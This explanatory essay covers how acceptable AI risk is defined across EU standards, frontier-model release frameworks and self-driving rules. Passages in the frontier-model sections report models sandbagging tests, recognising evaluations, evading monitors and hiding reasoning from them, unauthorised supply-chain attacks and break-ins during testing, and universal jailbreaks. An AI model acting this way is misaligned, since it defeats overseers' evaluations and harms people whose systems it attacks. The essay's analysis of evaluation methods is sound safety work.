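6. **Residual risk.** It evaluates what remains of each risk after these measures, and then the *overall residual risk*, which is everything that remains taken together.
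7. **Monitoring.** It collects information once people are using the detector, and acts on what it learns.

Testing, sometimes in real homes, provides evidence during the process. The first step determines what counts as passing. The draft requires the provider's criteria to be objective but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

### Two providers with the same detector

Suppose Provider A and Provider B each develop the same fall detector and expect to sell it to 10,000 people who live alone. The figures here are invented. About once every two years, each user falls and cannot get up, so there are 5,000 such falls a year. If nobody is alerted, one in 20 of these falls leads to serious harm. The detector misses 4% of them, or 200 a year, so about ten people a year are seriously harmed.

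Provider A compares this with having no detector, in which case 250 people would be seriously harmed (5,000 ÷ 20). It requires a detector to prevent at least 90% of that harm, so its limit is 25 people a year, and the detector passes.

Provider B compares its detector with the best one already on sale, which misses 2% of falls. With that product, 100 falls would go undetected and five people would come to serious harm. Provider B therefore sets its limit at five cases of serious harm, and its own detector fails.

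Provider B first makes the detector more sensitive. It now misses only 2% of falls but raises more false alarms, so 2% of users unplug it. Those 200 people have 100 undetected falls a year, which seriously harm five of them. The other 9,800 users have 98 undetected falls, which seriously harm about five more. The total number of people seriously harmed is still about ten. Guide 51 warns against reducing one risk in a way that creates another, and evaluating the overall residual risk should reveal this mistake.

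Provider B then restores the old setting and has a carer phone anyone whose home shows no movement by 9 a.m. Help now arrives sooner after an undetected fall, and only one in 50 of these falls leads to serious harm. With 200 undetected falls a year, four people are seriously harmed, so the product passes.

| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference case | No detector | Best detector on sale |
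| Limit on people seriously harmed each year | 25 | 5 |
| Result for the original detector | 10, passes | 10, fails |
| People seriously harmed each year by falls the final product misses | 10 | 4 |

Both providers' criteria are objective in the sense that anyone with the data could check whether a product meets them. The draft's annex on objective evidence for establishing the criteria defines such evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something". Data can show that 250 people would come to harm without a detector, or that a competitor misses only 2% of falls, but neither provider could show from data alone that it had chosen the right reference case for setting the limit.

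The draft restricts the choice a little by requiring providers to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which means what people in the field currently accept as good practice. An assessor could tell Provider A that good practice includes looking at better products, but Provider A could reply that one competitor's product is not yet general practice.

### Should the standard set the limit?

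CEN-CENELEC has good reasons to leave the limits out. The standard has to work for fall detectors, recruitment software and systems that help run power grids, and no single number could cover them all. Counting the people seriously harmed per year makes sense for a fall detector but is useless for a tool that sorts job applications. Members of CEN and CENELEC, which come from 34 countries, would also struggle to agree on numbers. A number can also become a target. If the standard had allowed detectors to miss 4% of falls, a company that already met that limit would have less reason to do better, and the committee might need years to tighten it.

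Medical device makers have long set their own acceptable levels of risk under the standard ISO 14971, but this is a limited precedent for AI. An independent body has to approve most of the riskier medical devices, and many devices also have their own standards with specific tests. Under the AI Act, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most of the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, so one company can set the limit, measure the risk and declare that its product passes.

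That company also saves money if the limit is loose, while its users bear the risk. Guide 51 ties tolerable risk to the values of society, but nothing in the example ensures that Provider A's decision reflects them. The people who would use its detector might have asked why it compared the product with nothing at all. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public draft of a related standard on quality management, recommends consulting people whose rights a system could affect, and suggests "defining risk acceptability criteria" as one purpose. However, the recommendation is in an annex that providers do not have to follow.

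The draft on risk management also fits poorly with the drafting guidance. According to CEN-CENELEC, a harmonised standard must not let its users "decide on the specification", but the draft lets providers decide what risk is acceptable. A standard should also set requirements for products, not for a company's competence or resources, but the draft has a clause on the competence of providers' staff. The staff clause is easy to defend, because Article 9 itself requires companies to run a risk management system, and a standard for that article has to regulate the company to some extent. But this does not explain why a company should set its own limit on acceptable risk.

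A standard this general probably cannot set numerical limits, but it could make it harder for providers to abuse their freedom to choose them. It could require providers to publish their reference case and limit, and to justify any limit looser than that of comparable products. The AI Act requires them to document their risk management for the authorities but not for the public. Committees could also write narrower standards for common products. Guide 51 describes such a structure, with basic standards for general principles, group standards for families of products and product standards for particular ones. A product standard for fall detectors could set one limit on missed falls for all providers, including Provider A and Provider B. The same problem arises when AI developers set their own thresholds for releasing a new model.

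### When the harm is to someone's rights

Guide 51 defines harm as damage to health, property or the environment. The European draft adds fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. VDE, a German engineering association, describes this as an extension of the approach in ISO 14971. The extension means that providers now need criteria for when a risk to someone's rights is acceptable.

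There is a serious legal argument that a standard cannot certify that a risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, any limit on a right must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary and proportionate. Courts apply these conditions to a particular interference and its purpose. Suppose the provider of a recruitment tool decides to accept a risk that the tool will wrongly reject one applicant in 1,000 because of their ethnic origin. Each applicant rejected this way has the same claim, whether she is the only one or one of 50. Treating other applicants fairly does not make up for discriminating against her, whereas the falls that a fall detector catches do count in its favour. Neither a committee of experts nor a company has a democratic mandate to decide how many such cases are acceptable.

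One reply is that judges also weigh interests against each other. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* links the Act's idea of acceptable residual risk to the legal principle of proportionality and to a rule from safety engineering, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that rule, a company keeps reducing a risk until further measures would cost far more than the risk reduction is worth.

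The two tests are less alike than they sound. A court applying proportionality asks, among other things, whether a less intrusive measure would have achieved the same aim, while the engineering rule requires another precaution only if it is worth its cost. If removing the last traces of discrimination from a recruitment tool were very expensive, its provider might pass the engineering test without removing them. But the provider would find the tool much harder to defend in court if ordinary interviews could fill the same jobs without discriminating.

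A stronger reply to the objection is that meeting a harmonised standard has a limited legal effect. In its request for the standards, the European Commission limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act that a standard covers. The presumption does not extend to discrimination law, and the rejected applicant can still sue. The legal argument therefore refutes any claim that a system respects people's rights because it meets the standard, but it does not rule out requiring providers to look for discrimination before they sell a system and to reduce what they find.

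The drafters have partly recognised that rights are different. The draft on quality management takes its definition of severity from an earlier version of the draft on risk management, and that definition does not require a number. For rights, it covers the nature and strength of the harm, how many people it affects, whether anyone can put it right and whether children are at risk. These factors are sensible, but the definition gives them no weights, so two careful assessors could reach different verdicts, as the three psychiatrists did with their shared rubric.

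### Turning "fair" into a number

Bias seems easier to standardise than privacy or dignity, because anyone can count how often a system favours one group. According to Roberts and Ziosi, the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027 treats bias as one kind of inaccuracy and leaves fairness aside. By contrast, under the well-known American *four-fifths rule*, a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's.

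The two approaches can produce opposite results. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. One tool selects all 100 qualified applicants and no one else. It makes no mistakes, but it fails the four-fifths rule because the women's selection rate is only 67% of the men's (40% ÷ 60%). A second tool selects 50 qualified men and all 40 qualified women. It passes the rule at exactly 80%, but all ten of its errors are rejections of qualified men.

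Neither number is enough to decide which tool is fair. Someone who thinks each job should go to a qualified applicant will prefer the first, but someone who suspects that fewer women count as qualified because of past discrimination may prefer the second. Such discrimination could also distort the measure of accuracy, because if "qualified" means that earlier managers rated similar people highly, a perfectly accurate tool will reproduce those managers' prejudices.

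An international standard that adopted the four-fifths rule would also give companies false confidence in some of the countries where they used it. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a system following the rule would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom. That is probably too sweeping, but British law has no fixed 80% threshold, so a tool could pass the American test and still discriminate unlawfully.

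Language models make the problem harder because they mostly write text. If a model drafts job references and tends to call men "brilliant" and women "hard-working", there is no selection rate to compare. Developers also update the models often, and other companies build them into products for many purposes. Established methods for reducing bias were mostly designed for systems with one task, such as sorting applications, where a tester knows what a correct result is.

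Roberts and Ziosi chose a varied group of 50 interviewees, including people who write standards, people at rival organisations such as industry consortia, and people in government and business who use standards. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning the researchers had set questions but could follow up on the answers. They asked which AI standards exist, whether these suit the most advanced systems, and whether standards bodies are the right organisations to fill the gaps. Interviews were a reasonable method because little public information exists about who drafts or adopts standards.

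Most interviewees thought international standards could help make language models fairer. Many doubted that standards bodies could handle questions of value, because members have to put their disagreements in technical terms. One explained that the bodies are used to defining proper procedures, not resolving ethical questions. Others thought the bodies could still offer technical guidance as long as they did not prescribe an ethical position. The interviewees were chosen for variety, so the sample cannot show how common each view is, and some had an interest in their own organisation getting the work. Even so, the doubts fit the European committee's approach, which standardises a procedure and leaves the acceptable level open.

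Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the traditional bodies should focus on well-established problems and general management practices, and leave detailed technical specifications to faster organisations such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes. This makes sense for questions such as how to run a test, but it is riskier for fairness, because whoever writes the detailed test also chooses between the two recruitment tools. An industry consortium could make that choice faster than ISO, but with fewer safeguards against its members' interests.

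### Who sits on the committee

If committees make value judgements, it matters who belongs to them. ISO and IEC's joint AI committee has 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees called AI the most diverse standards process they had worked on. But interviewees also said that civil society groups, smaller companies and countries in the Global South have too little influence, mainly because taking part takes so much time and money. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours.

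Each country has one vote in ISO and IEC, which should limit the power of any single company, but some interviewees said that large companies get around this by placing experts on several national committees. OpenAI and several other AI developers, however, were largely absent, according to the interviews, and prefer newer organisations that work faster. The people who know the most advanced systems best may therefore contribute little to the standards for them.

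Broader participation can also slow a committee down. Some interviewees complained that new members reopened questions on which the committee had nearly agreed, which is a real problem when a standard already takes 18 to 36 months. But on a question such as what counts as fair, an agreement reached before the affected groups joined has little value, and reopening it may be the reason to invite them.

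The European committee, JTC 21, has tried to include more people by setting up a task group on inclusiveness. EU law also recognises organisations that represent trade unions, consumer groups and small businesses in standards work. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the committee finished its draft on risk management in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public could comment. The German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), then went on sale from €173.40. A campaign group can probably afford a copy more easily than the staff time to read it and attend the meetings.

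The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the process, asking the Commission how it reviews the standards, how transparent their development is and whether enough groups take part. According to the Ombudsman, the Commission replied that it assesses each harmonised standard and publishes a reference in the Official Journal only if the assessment is positive. A public authority therefore makes the final decision, but it sees a finished text, and a reader cannot easily find out who argued for leaving the risk limits open or why. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

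### Skipping the final vote

A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote on the draft. The committee then revises the text, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final version. CEN-CENELEC recommend allowing 18 weeks to deal with the comments and prepare that version.

In October 2025, with the AI standards running late, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a standard was positive, the national bodies could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

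A trade union might object during the enquiry that providers should not set their own risk limits. Under these measures, the committee could agree with the union and still publish the first edition unchanged. Companies would then build their procedures around that edition and have a reason to resist changes in the second. CEN and CENELEC answer that the enquiry remains open to everyone and that the working groups see each draft beforehand. They also had a good reason to hurry, because companies without a standard would have to interpret the AI Act on their own.

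That reason is now weaker because a law amending the AI Act, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The law's preamble gives the delayed standards as one reason why compliance had become a heavier burden than expected (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). With more time, the committee could answer the comments on risk limits before it publishes the standard.

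### Which standards are finished

The first standard to support the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. The standard on risk management was still a draft that autumn. ELOT's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a Greek consultation that closed on 30 June, while the German one ran until 11 November.

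The 2025 draft on quality management lists the other main standards in the programme. Each has to make different words from the AI Act usable:

| Standard | What it has to define or test | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Acceptable risk | 9 |
| prEN 18284, supported by prEN 18283 on bias | Good-quality data | 10 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | 12–14 |
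| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 |

The quality standard EN 18286 settles very little about what makes an AI system good or safe, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announced that it "changes everything". It does give companies a recognised way to organise their compliance, and its citation shows that the Commission will accept a standard about a company's processes. The 2025 draft defines quality as a set of characteristics that fulfils regulatory requirements, and a note adds that this differs from the usual definition, which includes customers' expectations. Quality defined this way is easy to apply because it requires nothing beyond what the law already requires.

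Under the same draft, the presumption of conformity covers risk management only if the provider also has a system that complies with Article 9. A provider that follows the quality standard therefore still has to show that its residual risk is acceptable, and it has no presumption in its favour on that point until the Commission cites a standard on risk management.

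## Deciding that a frontier model is safe enough to release

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. No standard sets a limit on the risk from such a model, so its developer chooses one, much as the two makers of fall detectors did. The largest developers explain their choices in published safety frameworks. In these, they mostly avoid the word "safe" and instead list dangerous things a model might be able to do, the safeguards each ability calls for, and who decides whether those safeguards are good enough.

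### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: making biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could create a new kind of danger.

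Anthropic and Google DeepMind use similar thresholds in their *Responsible Scaling Policy* and *Frontier Safety Framework*. All three companies revise these documents, so an assessor has to check which version applied when a model came out. The table shows one threshold from a 2025 version of each document.

| Developer and danger | Operative words | What a tester can measure | What remains a judgement |
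|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyberattacks (Critical) | The model can exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" | Whether the attack works, whether the flaw was new, whether a person helped | "Many", "hardened", "critical" |
| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | The model can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use them | How much better novices do on related tasks with the model than without it | "Significantly", and which tasks are close enough to the real thing |
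| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks (February 2025) | The model cuts the cost of high-impact attacks by "an order of magnitude or more" | The cost of an attack with and without the model | "High impact", and which attackers to compare |

Google DeepMind's wording had the clearest number, but the company dropped it in September 2025. The new threshold was whether a model gave enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This is much harder to test, but it is closer to what people fear, since a tenfold saving on an attack that was already cheap may change little.

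OpenAI's framework defines some of its vague words more precisely. Harm is "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it gives a novice "meaningful" help compared with what the novice could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year was a good choice because, if the baseline were the previous year's best model, successive models could each add a little help without ever reaching the threshold.

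The safeguard requirements are less stable, because OpenAI may relax them if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's.

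### From a score to a verdict

OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have crossed the real threshold. The scoring rules can decide the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80%. GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, well below the threshold, but it refused many of the others. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. Counting them this way is sensible because someone who got past the refusals might find that the model knew the answers.

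The indicative thresholds are partly opinion. OpenAI discussed the question internally and surveyed 14 outside experts before setting provisional pass marks for three new tests of whether a model could help an expert design a novel biological threat. It acknowledged that each mark was difficult to set.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then considers the scores and any other evidence, such as expert attempts to misuse the model. It decides whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", while Google DeepMind gave it to "the appropriate corporate governance body".

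Release under OpenAI's framework depends on the word "sufficiently", which the framework does not quantify. The group can recommend release if it is "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient, so an outsider knows who has to be convinced but not what evidence would convince them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the standard for High safeguards "super vague" and argues that it is unclear what level of assurance would be enough. The criticism is fair. A company that has never faced a danger may have no honest number to offer, but it could still state in advance what result would make it refuse to release a model.

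### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra shows how these words worked in practice. It was the first model that the company rated Critical for cybersecurity.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it "cannot rule out" a Critical rating and pauses some work on Astra |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical and that its safeguards are sufficient for release |
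| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |
| 1 December | The UK's AI Security Institute publishes its test of Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra |

In the first announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI took a useful approach to the burden of proof by tightening security without waiting for proof that Astra had crossed the threshold. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made the rating definite. OpenAI's experts had let Astra work alone on a widely used browser and an operating system, and the model had found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

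Whether this met the definition depends on "many" and "hardened", which no tester can measure. Two products are not obviously "many", although OpenAI also relied on benchmarks and outside tests. It is also unclear what counts as "hardened". Astra first broke into a version of the browser that lacked some of the released product's protections, and only later into the official release. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found serious new flaws in real software but saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model also succeeded more often on challenges labelled "hard" than on "medium" ones, so difficulty for a human expert may be a poor guide to difficulty for an AI.

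Someone could therefore have argued for the lower rating. OpenAI chose the stricter reading, even though this meant delaying parts of the release and limiting access to the strongest cyber abilities.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, later provided independent evidence. It had built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while an earlier OpenAI model never did. The institute considered the result consistent with a Critical rating for both. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

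Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the test's limits. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. That is the right way to measure what a model can do, but the decision to release depended on what users could do with the safeguards on. The attacker's perfect score in December therefore supports OpenAI's rating but does not show whether "sufficiently" was correct.

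After a Critical rating, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new controls and continued the rest. It had also stopped some training for two weeks earlier, after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Whether the partial pause on Astra met the framework's halt requirement depends on when the safeguards counted as specified, which only requires writing them down. The framework separately requires adequate safeguards during development, but a drafter who wants work to stop until they exist should write "installed and tested" instead of "specified".

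OpenAI published some of its evidence for the release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems when their assigned task was too hard, the predecessor tried in 56% of cases and Astra never did. But Astra was also better at hiding its reasoning from the systems that monitor it. OpenAI gave its full argument only in an internal report, partly because the details could help attackers. Readers of the public summary can see that the safeguards improved, but they can't tell how much worse the safeguards would have had to be for the leadership to decide against release.

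### "Catastrophic", "critical" and "systemic" risk in law

Legislators have defined unacceptable outcomes for frontier models too, at very different sizes.

| Text | Term | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident |
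| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Critical harm | At least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | No number |

Suppose a model helps someone carry out an attack that kills 300 people. That is a catastrophe under the California law and a critical harm under the New York bill, but it falls below the level of harm that OpenAI's own framework is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore wrote a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. This document still mentions only "fatalities", while the California law also counts serious injuries.

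The numbers define how bad an outcome has to be, but none of these texts sets a limit on how likely it may be. SB 53 covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to the harm. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing such risks, but it doesn't specify an acceptable probability. A company that tolerated a 1% chance of catastrophe and one that tolerated a 0.001% chance could both comply.

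New York's legislature originally went further, passing a bill in June 2025 that forbade developers to release a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Unreasonable" is an open-ended term that courts already use in negligence cases, where they ask what precautions a sensible person would have taken. A judge would have had to apply it to a technology with almost no history of accidents. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's approach.

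The EU comes nearest to a rule about release. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires a "risk acceptance determination". The developer defines levels of risk, adds a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. A template from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, puts this step after identifying and analysing the risks. As in the draft European standard on risk management, the company chooses its own limit, but it has to write the limit down and a regulator can ask for the reasons behind it.

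The law can also lead a company to cover dangers that its own definitions had excluded. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not fit the company's criteria, including the definition of severe harm. The later *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the danger again as "harmful manipulation", such as interference in elections. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and has not yet set levels for it, though it has for the other risks.

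A vague term earlier in a law can make a careful definition of risk irrelevant. Under the AI Act, only a "general-purpose" model can have systemic risk, and such a model must display "significant generality", which the Act does not define. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examined ESM3, a model that designs proteins. They judged that it could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack, and the Act's recitals mention lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk. But the Commission, in its guidelines, expects a general-purpose model to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 works with protein sequences, so it appears to fall outside the Act's systemic-risk obligations regardless of how dangerous it is.

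The same guidelines contain a threshold of 10²³ calculations during training. Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download, used ten times as many, but this is probably a mistake. A common rule of thumb multiplies a model's size by the amount of training data and then by six, which gives about 6.5 × 10²¹ for one pass through the data (1.4 billion × 771 billion × 6). Their figure fits the largest version much better. If it is a mistake, the smallest version, which is the hardest to control, would fall below the computing threshold as well as failing the language criterion, and redefining "generality" would not be enough to cover it.

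### Withdrawing a model without published criteria

The United States has also controlled releases without telling the public what a model must do to pass. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still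 refusing to release information about the framework in early November.

Officials have decent reasons to keep some discretion. Only a handful of frontier models appear each year, and by Kaplow's reasoning a few dissimilar cases rarely justify the effort of writing a fixed test. Such a test would also become outdated quickly. Astra got a perfect score on one of OpenAI's cyber benchmarks, and OpenAI retired two others because models had become too good at them. If officials published their exact tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers would learn which abilities worried the government most. Some of the evidence may be classified. And if a model can help someone shut down a power grid, officials cannot spend a year consulting on a definition before they act.

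If the criterion is secret, developers cannot build models to meet it. Customers who lost access to Anthropic's models for 19 days could not judge whether the danger justified the withdrawal, or what had changed by 1 July. Outsiders also can't distinguish a withdrawal on safety grounds from one that punishes a company the government dislikes. Officials who never state their reasons cannot build up the consistent decisions that would gradually give an open-ended word a meaning. And a framework is not very voluntary if companies suspect that refusing will lead to export controls.

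The arguments for secrecy apply mostly to the contents of the tests, and much less to the criterion, the name of the official who decides, the deadline, or a summary of the reasons. AISI withheld details of its simulated network, but *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains what the test was for and under what conditions AISI ran the models. The US government could keep its tests secret and still publish that much. In an emergency, it could act first and give its reasons within a few weeks.

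### How many clean trials support a number

A published criterion might include a maximum failure rate, such as a model helping with fewer than one in 10,000 forbidden requests. Simple statistics show how much testing is needed to check this.

If a model fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance that testers see no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. That rate is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

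| Trials without a failure | Failure rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1% |
| 3,000 | Below 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Below 0.01% |

"95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a test would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be much lower than the limit. One failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The rule also works in reverse. According to Thesis9, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's network in 12 runs out of 12. The approximation is rough for so few trials, but the exact formula puts the failure rate below 22%, so the model would probably succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. A few tests can therefore give strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but showing that something almost never happens takes far more. Even a very low rate may be too high, because if users make a million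 risky requests a day, a rate of 0.01% allows 100 safety failures daily.

The calculation rests on four assumptions:

1. The trials are independent of each other.
2. They are a fair sample of the situations the model will meet after release.
3. The testers notice every failure.
4. The testers fix the number of trials beforehand, and nobody changes the model or its safeguards afterwards.

Testers can easily mistake repeated trials for independent ones. Suppose they write 300 requests and have a program reword each one 100 times. They now have 30,000 trials, but if the model treats all the versions of a request alike, only 300 are independent, and a result with no failures supports a failure rate "below 1%" instead of "below 0.01%". Missed failures matter just as much. If a grader catches only half of the failures, 300 independent trials with no recorded failures support a limit of 2%. Developers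 who fix a failure and repeat the same 300 requests learn mainly that they fixed it, so they need new requests for the next round.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use breaks the second assumption. If a model recognises 99% of tests and never fails in those, but fails 10% of the time in real use and in the tests it doesn't recognise, its failure rate in testing is only 0.1% (1% × 10%). It has a 74% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, in which case the testers would report a failure rate "below 1%" when the rate in real use is 10%. More trials of the same kind would reveal that the model sometimes fails, but would still understate its failure rate in real use by a factor of 100.

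Astra could do badly in tests on purpose without the monitors noticing when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI also saw some cases in which Astra tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew about the monitoring. The Preparedness Framework calls deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*, and its remedies are to find a way of testing that overcomes it or to assume that the model is more capable than its scores indicate.

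Even when a model is not pretending, a clean result in one set of situations may also reveal little about another. In OpenAI's tests with tempting targets, Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems. But on 28 September, less than four weeks after the release, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised *supply-chain attacks*, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The two findings are compatible because the situations were different. OpenAI added a similar warning to the system card six days after the release, saying that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

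### Attackers who keep trying

The rule of three assumes that requests arrive more or less at random, whereas an attacker searches for one that works. If a model's true failure rate is 0.01%, the upper limit that 30,000 trials without a failure would support, someone who makes 30,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A program can make that many attempts quickly. Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% would give an attacker a 59% chance of getting past the model within ten tries, if the tries were independent. OpenAI therefore has further layers of protection, including programs that block dangerous answers and staff who ban accounts.

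An attacker also learns from each attempt. Once someone finds a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that works on many forbidden requests, they can share it, and the failure rate may jump from almost zero to almost 100% for everyone who uses it. OpenAI accepts that such jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind.

It therefore makes more sense to measure resistance to attackers by the effort they need to succeed. In one of its tests, OpenAI gives an automated attacker a number of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it resists all of them. A criterion could similarly require, for example, that ten specialists with full access to the safeguards' design find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours. Setting the number of hours would still require a judgement about which attackers to plan for, because a criminal gang might give up after 1,000 hours but a foreign intelligence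 service would not.

Such a result also becomes weaker evidence when someone invents a better attack. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems of the time, which weakened any earlier result from tests that did not include it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company to record the foreseeable conditions in which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer hold. A new method of attack is an obvious condition to list, along with who has to repeat the tests and how soon.

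## Using a human being as the benchmark: automated driving

Unlike the developer of a frontier model, the developer of a self-driving car can compare it with a familiar system that has an accepted level of risk, because people already drive and societies tolerate some of the harm they cause. British and international lawmakers therefore chose a human driver as the benchmark. They had to decide which human driver to use and how to find out whether a machine drives as well as that driver.

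### Which human driver?

The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend changes to the law, spent four years reviewing the rules for self-driving vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation document of 17 June, lists the three standards they considered. Depending on the standard, a self-driving vehicle would have to:

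1. match the safety of a competent and careful driver
2. match the safety of someone who never causes an accident through their own fault
3. be safer overall than the average driver.

Everyone who replied to the commissions wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about which standard to use. The commissions left that choice to the government and recommended only that ministers be required to publish a standard. The government then proposed the first option, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed.

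The main problem with using the average driver as a benchmark is that the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Suppose 90 out of 100 drivers each crash once every million miles, and the other 10 each crash 11 times. If they all drive the same distance, the average is two crashes per million miles ((90 × 1 + 10 × 11) ÷ 100). A self-driving car that crashes 1.5 times per million miles beats the average but is more dangerous than 90 of the 100 drivers. It makes the roads safer if it replaces a drunk driver, but less safe if it replaces a careful one. A car that matches the careful drivers doesn't make the roads less safe, whoever it replaces.

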